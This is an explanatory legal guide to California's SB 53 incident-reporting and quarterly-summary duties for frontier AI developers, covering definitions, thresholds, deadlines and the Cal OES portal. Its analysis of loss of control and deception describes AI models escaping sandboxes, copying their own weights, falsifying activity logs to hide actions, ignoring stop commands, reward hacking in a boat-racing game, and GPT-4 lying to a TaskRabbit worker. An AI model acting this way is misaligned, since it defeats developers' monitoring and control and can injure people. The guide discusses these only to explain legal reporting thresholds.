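# Reporting deadlines under California's SB 53: critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use

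## Who must report, about which models, and to whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is a law on the safety of the AI models that take the most computing power to train. Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, the industry's term for the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that build these models must publish certain safety documents and report serious safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. The biggest companies must also report to the authorities every three months on the dangers of using their own models in-house.

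The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that give lawmakers' reasons for requiring reports. Finding (i) is that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. Under the broader finding (m), public authorities need prompt notice of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" so that they can respond if a frontier model turns out to have capabilities that threaten the public. Only finding (m) covers dangerous capabilities that emerge while a model is still inside the company, which can happen months before any customer uses it. A September 2025 analysis of the bill by California Assembly committee staff described the aim more plainly, as making sure that somebody tracks severe events and deals with them in time.

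### Models and developers

The definitions build on one another, starting with the *foundation model*, an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general purposes and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The term covers the language models behind chatbots but not a program that can only read mammograms.

A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. For example, if a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

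A foundation model is a frontier model if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold, regardless of how capable it is. The Legislature acknowledged in finding (n) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too and need a separate law. For now, the act encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their foundation models below the threshold.

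A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started to train one. The definition doesn't depend on where the developer has its offices, but the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. On the wording of the statute, a firm that downloads somebody else's model and briefly fine-tunes it does not become a frontier developer. The count for a frontier model includes the original training run, but the firm didn't supply that computing power.

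Because intention is enough, a company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a training run that it plans to take past the threshold. It is less clear whether the unfinished model is already a frontier model, because the definition uses the past tense. It covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model early in its run has not yet reached that total.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. A frontier developer that has never sold anything is therefore large if its parent company's revenue was above the threshold. Revenue in 2025 determines a company's status for 2026, so a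 frontier developer that first passes $500 million in the middle of 2026 becomes large on January 1, 2027.

To *deploy* a frontier model is to make it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model is not deployment, so a company can send an unreleased model to outside safety testers without deploying it. The act requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, but deployment does not trigger any of the three timed duties.

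### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of "catastrophic risk" affects both reporting duties, because the quarterly summary covers only catastrophic risk and two of the four kinds of critical safety incident depend on the term.

A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable and material, and it has to come from what a frontier developer does with a frontier model: developing it, storing it, using it or deploying it. The risk must be that this activity will contribute materially, though not necessarily alone, to harm on a very large scale. That means either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses and damage above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident a frontier model must be doing at least one of these things:

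- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

Each part of this definition narrows the term. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so an incident that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 exceeds the threshold. Two similar incidents that kill 30 people each do not, because the harm must come from a single incident. The incident must also involve conduct on the list. If a gang uses a model to break into a power company and directs it closely throughout, the attack falls outside the second item because the model had human supervision, even if the damage runs to several billion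 dollars. The attack would have to qualify under another item, for instance because the model had evaded its developer's control. An attack that a model carries out on its own does not need to qualify under another item.

The act excludes three sources of risk from the definition. The first is information that a model outputs, if a person could get it in substantially similar form from a public source other than a foundation model. Another company's chatbot does not qualify as such a source. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

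Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data or stolen trade secrets could count. Under section 22757.16, however, a fall in the value of equity is not damage to or loss of property. If news of an AI-run cyberattack cut the victim's market value by $20 billion, that loss would not count toward the $1 billion threshold, and the costs of the attack itself would have to reach it.

SB 53's whistleblower protections, in the Labor Code, contain a near-copy of the definition, which may confuse readers who search the codes. It uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model", so the law protects employees who raise concerns about a wider class of models than the reporting duties cover.

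### The three timed duties

The reports go mainly to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The act required Cal OES to set up a way for developers to file, and the agency built an online portal, which is linked from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Developers use the portal to file reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, both of which are confidential. Members of the public can also report incidents there, but they have no duty or deadline to do so.

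| Duty | Who owes it | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-day report | Every frontier developer | Discovering a critical safety incident that involves one of its frontier models | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES |
| 24-hour disclosure | Every frontier developer | Discovering that a critical safety incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction |
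| Quarterly summary | Large frontier developers only | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer gives Cal OES in writing | Cal OES |

A critical safety incident is any of four kinds of event: certain breaches of a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output), harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, injury or death from loss of control of a model, or certain cases of a model deceiving its developer.

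Both incident duties, in section 22757.13(c), apply to "a frontier developer", while the quarterly summary, in section 22757.12(d), is required only of "a large frontier developer". Who must report an incident therefore doesn't depend on revenue. A startup with no income but one training run large enough to qualify must make the fifteen-day report and the 24-hour disclosure just as the biggest companies do, although the act's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. The California Assembly analysis likewise lists incident reports as due from "any frontier model developer", but it gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident, whereas the statute counts from when the developer discovers it.

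The act names Cal OES as the recipient for every duty except the 24-hour disclosure. For that disclosure, the developer must decide which authority suits the incident. If the threat is to a particular building, the local police may be a better choice than a state portal.

Cal OES may also let developers meet the incident-reporting requirements by following a federal standard. It can designate, by regulation, a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to address catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated standard then complies with California's incident-reporting section by meeting that standard, even if it doesn't require reports to the state. Failing to meet the standard would violate the California act. This option does not cover the quarterly summary, because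 a different section requires it.

### Companies known to be covered

The act creates no public register of frontier developers, and outsiders cannot easily measure how much computing power went into a model. The best public evidence that the act covers a company is what the company publishes to comply with it. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, so a company that publishes one under the act is in effect declaring that it is a large frontier developer.

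OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), as its frontier AI framework under the California act, and the document covers frontier models as the act defines them. The company had already treated itself as covered. In February, a watchdog group accused it of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI's paraphrase of the harm threshold can't replace the statute's wording, because the company gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example of severe harm, while the law also counts serious injuries.

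Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had endorsed the bill, published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The company described it as its framework for complying with SB 53 and kept an older document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary statement of its views on best practice. OpenAI also has two such documents, and its Preparedness Framework is the one that can go beyond the law. The document a company wrote for the statute is the one to read first when judging its compliance.

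The limits of the covered group are less clear. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed which companies the policy should cover among the design questions facing California a year after the law passed.

### Whether the text has changed

As of early December 2026, no enacted bill appears to amend sections 22757.11 to 22757.13, which contain SB 53's definitions and three timed duties. California passed other AI laws during the year, including SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), SB 813 adds a new chapter to the Government Code, and its title mentions no change to SB 53. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*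 (2026) describes the measures Newsom signed on September 30, which cover workplace surveillance, medical decisions, deepfakes and gene synthesis, among other things. One of them strengthens the California AI Transparency Act, a separate law about identifying AI-generated material. Bill titles and press releases are not the code itself, so a developer should still check the current wording before filing.

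In August, OpenAI said the state should amend the SB 53 framework "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On September 18, two years after vetoing a tougher bill, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) presents the recommendations that followed, which include wider incident reporting and a state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. These proposals do not yet bind any developer. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027 (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges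 January Action*).

To keep the act current with the technology, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Among other things, the department must consider whether a company can tell before training starts that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department is not required to review the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

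## Deciding whether an event is a critical safety incident

The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, so a developer must classify an event to know whether it has to report it. Cal OES's reporting page links to the bill but gives no advice on the definition, so the developer must rely largely on the statute. The act also requires the reporting form to include a place to explain why the incident qualifies.

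An event is a critical safety incident if it involves a frontier model and meets the test for any of the four kinds in section 22757.11(d): a breach of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or deception of the developer.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that, of the four kinds of critical safety incident, all but deception require actual harm. They add that New York and Illinois define the term the same way in their own laws, so the same difficulties arise in those states.

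The July 2025 version of the bill defined critical safety incidents more broadly than the final text. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), that version covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if it hurt nobody. It also covered loss of control that damaged property, and deception whether or not it pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe. By September 5 the Legislature had narrowed all three categories. In a second analysis, for a hearing on September 11, the committee listed this among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns and said it limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". This history makes it hard to argue that the final text covers something the Legislature deliberately removed.

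### Breaches of model weights

A weight breach is a critical safety incident if:

- someone gained access to the weights of a frontier model, modified them or exfiltrated them (copied them out of the developer's systems);
- the access, modification or copying was unauthorized; and
- death or bodily injury resulted.

Someone who logs in to a chatbot with a stolen password gains access to the model but not to its weights. A thief who takes only source code or customer records doesn't gain access to the weights either. The statute does not limit who commits the breach, so it could be an outside hacker or an employee without permission. The wording could even cover a model that copies its own weights to an outside server.

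The injury does not have to be serious, so one broken wrist would be enough. The definition of catastrophic risk counts only "serious injury", and the 24-hour disclosure depends on a risk of death or "serious physical injury", but the wording here is only "bodily injury".

Stealing a model's weights doesn't injure anyone by itself, though, so the harm will usually come later, from what somebody does with the stolen model. Suppose a gang steals a model's weights in March, and in October uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft became a critical safety incident only in October. The act requires only that the breach "results in" the injury, so it is unclear how close the link must be. The hospital death fairly clearly qualifies, but the connection to the theft is much weaker if someone falls ill after following bad medical advice from a pirated copy of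 the model.

### Property damage and the Labor Code definition

Property damage alone does not make a weight theft reportable. If a foreign intelligence service copies weights that cost $400 million to produce, and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report a weight breach to Cal OES.

SB 53 contains two definitions of "critical safety incident" that are easy to confuse. The broader one is in the whistleblower chapter, at section 1107 of the Labor Code. It also counts a breach of model weights that causes "damage to, or loss of, property", and it covers all foundation models, as does that chapter's definition of catastrophic risk. The narrower definition governs reporting, because each definition applies only "for purposes of this chapter" and the duty to report is in the same chapter as the narrower one.

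The Labor Code definition helps determine which employees the law protects. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a broader definition protects more people. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that, on a broad interpretation, anyone working on information security at a frontier developer could be covered, since their job includes preventing unauthorized access that might lead to a loss of property. An employee may therefore be protected because their work involves a type of event that the employer would not have to report.

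Published summaries sometimes mix the two definitions or leave out conditions. The law firm Goodwin quotes the Labor Code's phrase "loss of control of a foundation model" when describing what developers must report. The short version in the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* lists unauthorized transfer or modification of weights without any harm condition, although the longer version below it requires death or bodily injury.

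### Harm from a catastrophic risk

The statute describes this kind of incident as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This description is difficult to apply because the statute does not define "materialization".

Suppose terrorists make a nerve agent with expert-level help from a frontier model and release it in a train station. The agent could have killed hundreds of people, but the ventilation clears the air quickly, and the attack kills 12 people and seriously injures 20. Nobody stole any weights, and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer, so the attack could be reportable only as harm from a catastrophic risk.

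On a narrow reading, the attack is not reportable, because a catastrophic risk materializes only when harm exceeds the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, and this attack killed or seriously injured 32 people. Arnold and Llerena read the clause this way and call the result "an exceptionally high bar" for a basic, low-cost report. Ordinary usage supports their reading. A risk of flooding materializes when there is a flood, not when heavy rain drains away.

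The rest of the definition supports them too. A model evading its developer's control is one of the listed routes to a catastrophic risk. If any harm were enough, an incident in which a dangerous model escaped and wrecked $50,000 worth of equipment could be reportable as harm from a catastrophic risk, even though the Legislature removed property damage from the loss-of-control test.

On a wide reading, the risk materializes when the dangerous event takes place, and any resulting harm is sufficient, so the train station attack would be reportable. The best argument for this reading is that the clause refers to "harm" without specifying an amount. If "materialization" already meant mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, the words "harm resulting from" would add almost nothing. The bill also directs that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which include giving the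 authorities prompt notice of emerging risks. An alert in the National Law Review describes the clause as covering "any harm" from such a risk, but only in a one-line paraphrase, without argument.

Even the wide reading requires a foreseeable and material risk of harm on a catastrophic scale, whatever the actual damage. If an AI agent wipes one small firm's database and never had the means to do much more, the event is not a critical safety incident under either reading.

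The narrow reading seems more likely right, mainly because the wide one would undo much of the September narrowing. State officials have also taken a restrained view of the definition as a whole. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another company in 2026, a Cal OES official said the event "did not meet the threshold", and a spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, that the act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither remark settles what "materialization" means. A developer in real doubt can file anyway, since the act penalizes large developers for failing to report but not for an honest report that proves unnecessary.

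### Loss of control

Losing control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. As with weight breaches, one minor injury is enough, but property damage alone is not. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the test as "injury or major property damage", which is closer to the July version of the bill than to the law.

The act doesn't define loss of control or specify whose control matters. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading the control of "its frontier developer or user", which suggests that a customer's loss of control could count, as well as the developer's.

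It is also unclear whether loss of control requires the model to resist or escape. The background section of the committee's September analysis describes loss of control broadly, to include models that act harmfully without a human overseer's direct control. One of its examples is a system that learned to score more points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and hitting other boats than it could by winning the race. The system pursued the score it was given in a way its developer had not expected, but it didn't escape from anyone. The same passage also discusses models that evade oversight, so lawmakers had both kinds of failure in front of them. However, a staff analysis is only background and can't supply a definition that the statute lacks.

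Some harmful errors are clearly not a loss of control. If a doctor asks a model for a dosage and acts on a wrong answer, the patient's injury comes from a bad output that the doctor was free to ignore. The case for loss of control is much stronger if an agent managing a hospital's drug orders keeps changing them after staff tell it to stop, and a patient receives the wrong drug. An agent that causes harm within seconds, before anyone has tried to stop it, is harder to classify.

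Arnold and Llerena think "loss of control" is hard to define and hard to prove. They think certain facts would help define it, including how much time and effort it took to stop the harm or regain control. This suggests that a developer could first investigate whether people's attempts to stop or correct the model worked.

### Deception of the developer

Deception requires no injury, but it has the longest test. All five of these elements must be present:

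1. A frontier model used deceptive techniques.
2. It used them against its frontier developer.
3. It used them to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. This took place outside the context of an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
5. The manner in which it took place "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* lists only the other three kinds of incident, so a developer that relied on it could miss this test.

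The act does not define "deceptive techniques." Arnold and Llerena warn that deception is notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intended. When a model gets around a restriction, observers may disagree about whether it used a trick or just used every available means to finish its task.

A model can defeat a developer's safeguards without deceiving the developer. For example, a model that exploits a software flaw to leave its sandbox (an isolated environment for running it) has subverted a control, but not necessarily by deception. If it then edits the activity log so that staff see nothing unusual, the case for deception is strong. Investigators can mostly avoid having to determine the model's intentions by checking whether it gave the developer false information or hid something. This is only an interpretation of the law, however, and a court might require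 more.

The model must also have deceived its developer. The committee's September analysis recounts that GPT-4, during testing, tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, it claimed to be a person with impaired vision. This was plainly deceptive, but it misled the worker rather than the developer, and the safeguard belonged to a website. The incident would fail the second and third elements even if it happened today in ordinary use.

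A model's unsuccessful attempt to subvert monitoring may count as a critical safety incident. The statute covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring, which describes the purpose of the techniques and does not clearly require them to work. A false log entry could therefore qualify even if an engineer spots it within a minute.

The evaluation exception covers tests in which developers or outside testers deliberately give a model a reason and an opportunity to deceive its overseers. Deception is the behavior these tests are designed to detect, so the developer does not have to report each instance as an incident.

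The scope of the exception is disputed. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running in 2026, a test of hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company.

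The wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading. The exception is for an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", and the behavior just described is deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. An evaluation of hacking, chemistry or coding has a different purpose, so the exception doesn't cover it. The exception also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or everyday use by the company's engineers, since neither is an evaluation. It applies only to the deception test, so if a model injures someone during an evaluation, the loss-of-control test still applies.

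It is unclear whether a general search for bad behavior counts as an evaluation designed to elicit deception when deception is one of 30 things on the list. A model might also deceive a mock monitor, as the test is meant to make it do, and then disable the real one. It is debatable whether the second act is still within the "context" of the evaluation. A written test plan that predates the run would be good evidence of what the designers meant to elicit.

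Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. The statute doesn't specify the baseline for the increase, which could be the developer's last assessment of the same model, its previous model, or the situation just before the deception. The word "materially" rules out trivial increases but sets no figure.

"Demonstrates" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the deception itself makes a catastrophe more likely, for example because the model switches off the system that would have caught an attack. Or it could mean that the deception reveals the model was more dangerous than the developer had believed. The second reading fits the word better, because to demonstrate something is to show it.

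Arnold and Llerena give some weight to the absence of physical injury and the limited financial loss in the OpenAI case, which they think left the event some distance from mass harm. Small losses are weak evidence because the element concerns risk, and a model can reveal a serious danger without doing any damage. Their stronger argument is that better hacking ability raises the potential consequences of a model's actions, but so do most improvements in AI, and not every improvement can amount to a material increase in catastrophic risk.

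They also point out that a developer often cannot tell whether an event was deceptive, or what it implies about future risk, without the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. Business groups had raised a similar concern about the bill's whistleblower provisions. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, they warned that researchers may disagree significantly over "what actions constitute risk".

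A large frontier developer can compare the event with its own published frontier AI framework, which must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and how it manages the risk of models circumventing oversight. If the company judged a model safe partly because its monitoring would catch misbehavior, and the model then fooled the monitoring, the company has lost one of its reasons for that judgment and would find it difficult to maintain that the risk was unchanged. The act does not make this comparison the test for a critical safety incident, but the company can carry it out and defend the result.

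### Five invented cases

Each of these cases involves a frontier model.

| Event | Critical safety incident? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy a model's weights. The developer puts its loss at $400 million. Nobody is injured. | No | A weight breach requires death or bodily injury. |
| During ordinary coding work at the company, a model disables its own logging and writes false entries to fill the gap. | Possibly | The model deceived its developer to subvert monitoring, outside any evaluation. The answer depends on whether this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. |
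| With no human supervision, a model carries out a cyberattack that destroys $300 million worth of data. Nobody is injured. | Probably not | The damage is below $1 billion. On the wide reading of "materialization" it would qualify, if there was a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophic damage. |
| A model operating a warehouse robot ignores repeated commands to stop, and the robot breaks a worker's wrist. | Yes | Loss of control caused bodily injury, which need not be serious. |
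| In a test of whether a model will deceive its monitor, it does so. Nobody is harmed. | No | The developer designed the evaluation to elicit this behavior. |

The logging case depends most on the details. If the model turned off logging because it was slowing the program down, and mentioned this in its summary of the work, there was no obvious deception. If it falsified the log to hide an attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server, the developer would have strong grounds to report, because evading a developer's control is one of the listed ways a model could lead to a catastrophe.

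The cyberattack would be reportable on either reading if it had caused another $800 million in damage. It could also be reportable if the developer or user had lost control of the model and this had caused a single injury. If the test in the last row had measured hacking ability, the exception would probably not apply, and the developer would have to check the remaining elements of deception.

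## Reporting within 15 days, or within 24 hours when lives are at risk

Under section 22757.13(c)(1), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. In the earlier example, the model was stolen in March and the hospital patient died in October. If the developer first learns of the death on November 9, the 15 days run from November 9. The developer already knew about the theft, but the act did not require it to report the theft alone.

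### When the 15 days start

The act does not define "discovering" or specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. An engineer might notice a falsified log on Monday, the incident team might read her message on Wednesday, and the lawyers might hear about it a week later. The section has no "should have known" clause, so a company that carelessly overlooks an incident has arguably not discovered it. A large frontier developer could still violate the act by overlooking an incident, because it must comply with its published framework, which must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents.

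It is also unclear how certain the developer has to be. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, uses a "reasonable belief" standard, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). California's act has no such phrase, so a developer can argue that suspecting an incident is not the same as discovering one. That seems right, since someone who smells gas has not yet discovered a leak. But if the 15 days started only when the developer's lawyers finished classifying the event, the developer could postpone the deadline by working slowly.

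A sensible middle reading is that the clock starts when the people responsible for incidents know the facts that make the event a critical safety incident, even if nobody has called it one yet. The wording gives this some support. Paragraph (1) refers to discovering an incident, which a person can do without knowing its legal classification, while paragraph (2), the emergency rule, refers to discovering *that* an incident poses a danger.

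This reading is hardest to apply to deception, because part of that test requires judging whether the model's behavior demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Engineers may find the false log entry on the first day but need three weeks to work out what it implies. A cautious developer would count from the day it found the entry and report what it knew by the deadline.

OpenAI's framework shows why the deadline's starting point matters. The company may first hear of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then assess its severity, investigate its cause and scope, and analyze whether the law requires a report. If it does, they gather the relevant information and file "within the required deadlines". The framework does not specify which of these steps counts as discovery. If discovery occurs when the company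 first hears of the possible incident, a two-week investigation would leave one day to file the report.

A developer may also never discover an incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes cases, found through stress tests, in which a developer can see the triggering event, such as the copying of its weights, but not the harm that follows outside its systems. If the developer never learns that anyone was hurt, the 15-day period does not start.

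The act has no record-keeping rule for incidents. Its five-year retention rule covers only what a developer redacts from published documents. A careful developer would nevertheless log, with the time and time zone:

- when the first alert or complaint arrived, and who read it;
- when staff learned each fact that the definition depends on, such as an injury or its cause;
- who decided whether the event qualified, when, and why;
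- when anyone first raised a danger to life, and whom the company told.

The log would let the company show that it met the deadline even if a court chose an early starting point.

### Counting the days

Suppose a developer discovers an incident on Friday, December 11, 2026. SB 53 has no rule for counting days, but California's Code of Civil Procedure has general ones. Section 12 of the code excludes the first day and includes the last, according to the 2010 version on the legal website Justia. Day 1 is therefore Saturday, December 12, and day 15 is Saturday, December 26.

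If the last day for an act required by law is a holiday, section 12a extends the period to the next day that is not a holiday. Saturdays count as holidays for this purpose, and section 10 makes Sundays holidays too. The developer therefore has until Monday, December 28.

These rules apply beyond lawsuits, despite the name of the code. Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 12a* covers time limits in "this or any other code or statute", which includes the Business and Professions Code, where SB 53's deadlines are. In *DeLeon v. BART*, a case about the time limit for suing a public body, the Supreme Court of California cited an earlier decision that had extended a 40-day limit because the last day was a Saturday. A separate rule, section 6707 of the Government Code, gives the same date. As printed in Justia's *2007 California Government Code Chapter 7. Holidays* (2007), it allows a filing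 with a state agency on the next business day if the last day is a Saturday or holiday.

A holiday can extend the deadline only if it falls on the last day. Christmas Day is day 14 in this example, so it counts like any other day. Some state holidays, including Columbus Day and Admission Day (September 9), don't extend the period under section 12a even when they fall on the last day, because Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 135* excludes them from its list of judicial holidays.

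The case for December 28 is therefore strong, although no court appears to have applied these rules to SB 53. The portal is online, so a developer can avoid the question by filing no later than Saturday, December 26.

### What the report must contain

The act requires the reporting form to include four items:

1. the date of the critical safety incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
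3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The first item, the date, can be hard to determine. The stolen model in the earlier example has at least two possible dates, the theft in March and the death in October. The form takes only one date, but the developer can give both in its description.

The statute requires only a short and plain description of the incident, so a developer can write an adequate report before it has finished investigating. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection overstated the requirement when it wrote in its September analysis that reports must include "a detailed description of the event".

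The fourth item is whether the incident was connected with the company's own use of its model, as opposed to a customer's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as whether the incident was associated with "the use of a frontier model". The state would learn almost nothing from an answer to that, since every reportable incident involves a frontier model. The law firm also leaves out the second item, the reasons the incident qualifies.

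The four required items don't include the date the developer discovered the incident, so a report that gives only those items doesn't show whether the developer filed on time. The developer also doesn't have to name the model, say whether the danger is continuing, or mention a 24-hour disclosure. The four items are a minimum, so Cal OES could ask for this additional information, and a developer can volunteer it in its description of the incident.

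### Using the portal

The Cal OES reporting page is headed "California Cybersecurity Integration Center", the name of the agency's cybersecurity unit. It provides a link and a QR code to a secure portal. The portal takes both incident reports and quarterly summaries, so a large developer should take care to choose the right type of submission. The page reproduces the statute's sentence on quarterly summaries but neither of the incident deadlines.

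The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page could cause confusion because it also has an input form, which is for comments on the act's definitions. The department warns commenters not to include confidential information in the form, and directs anyone with an incident to report to the Cybersecurity Integration Center.

### Amended reports and reports from the public

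A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", but it doesn't have to, and the act sets no deadline for an amendment. If a developer reports one injury on day 15 and learns a month later that there were six, the incident-reporting section does not require it to tell Cal OES about the other five.

Leaving a wrong report uncorrected could still be risky. Another section prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest early report that turns out to be wrong should be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption still applies if the developer relies on the report after learning that it was wrong. Amending the report would remove the doubt.

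A developer also has less reason to wait because it can amend its report. It can file a few sentences on time and add the results of its investigation later. If the investigation shows that the event was not a critical safety incident, the developer can say so in an amendment.

The public's option to report through the portal follows a recommendation by the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier AI bill, SB 1047. The committee's analysis quotes the group as favoring a hybrid system, in which developers have to report and users can choose to.

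An outsider will often struggle to fill in the form. A nurse who sees an AI agent give a patient the wrong drug can report the date and what happened, but may not know which model the agent runs on or how much computing power went into training it, so she would have trouble explaining why the incident qualifies. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. In November 2026, the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* listed how the state should triage incident information among the design choices still open.

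A report from the public does not start the developer's 15-day period, because the developer may not know about it. If Cal OES then asks the company about the incident, the company will find it hard to argue that it has not discovered the incident.

### The 24-hour disclosure

The faster duty, in paragraph (2), covers critical safety incidents that put someone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury.

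The 24-hour period starts when the developer discovers the danger, which may be after it discovers the incident. Suppose a company learns on December 11 that one of its models has injured a hospital patient, and a week later learns that the model is about to make the same error at three other hospitals. The 24 hours begin with the second discovery. The act does not define "imminent", but an injury that is already over is not an imminent risk. If the hospital had already shut the model off and nobody else was in danger, the company would have to file only the 15-day report.

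A developer shouldn't expect extra time at weekends. Section 12a refers to acts required "within a specified period of time", so a lawyer could argue that a 24-hour period ending on a Saturday extends to Monday. A court would probably reject that argument because the delay would defeat the purpose of an emergency notice.

#### Whom to tell

The recipient is an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", including any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The committee explained that law enforcement can respond quickly and effectively in ways that OES may not be able to. Because the statute uses the word "including", other bodies can also qualify. For example, a public health department might be appropriate for a pathogen release.

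The words "with jurisdiction" matter when the danger is outside California. If a model made by a San Francisco company is about to injure people at a factory in Ohio, the San Francisco police can do little about it directly, so the company should call the authorities in Ohio.

Published summaries disagree about who receives the 24-hour report. Mayer Brown (2025) correctly states that Cal OES receives reports within 15 days and an authority such as the police receives disclosures within 24 hours. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* combine these into a single report to Cal OES, due within 15 days or 24 hours. A developer that followed either of these two summaries might submit an online form instead of calling an emergency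 service such as the fire department.

Cal OES could be an appropriate authority in some cases, such as a danger spread across many California counties, but the act does not automatically make it one. A developer can tell Cal OES within 24 hours in addition to contacting the people who can respond. The act's public-records exemption lists reports to Cal OES but not disclosures to other authorities, so it may not cover a notice to the police.

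#### "As required by law"

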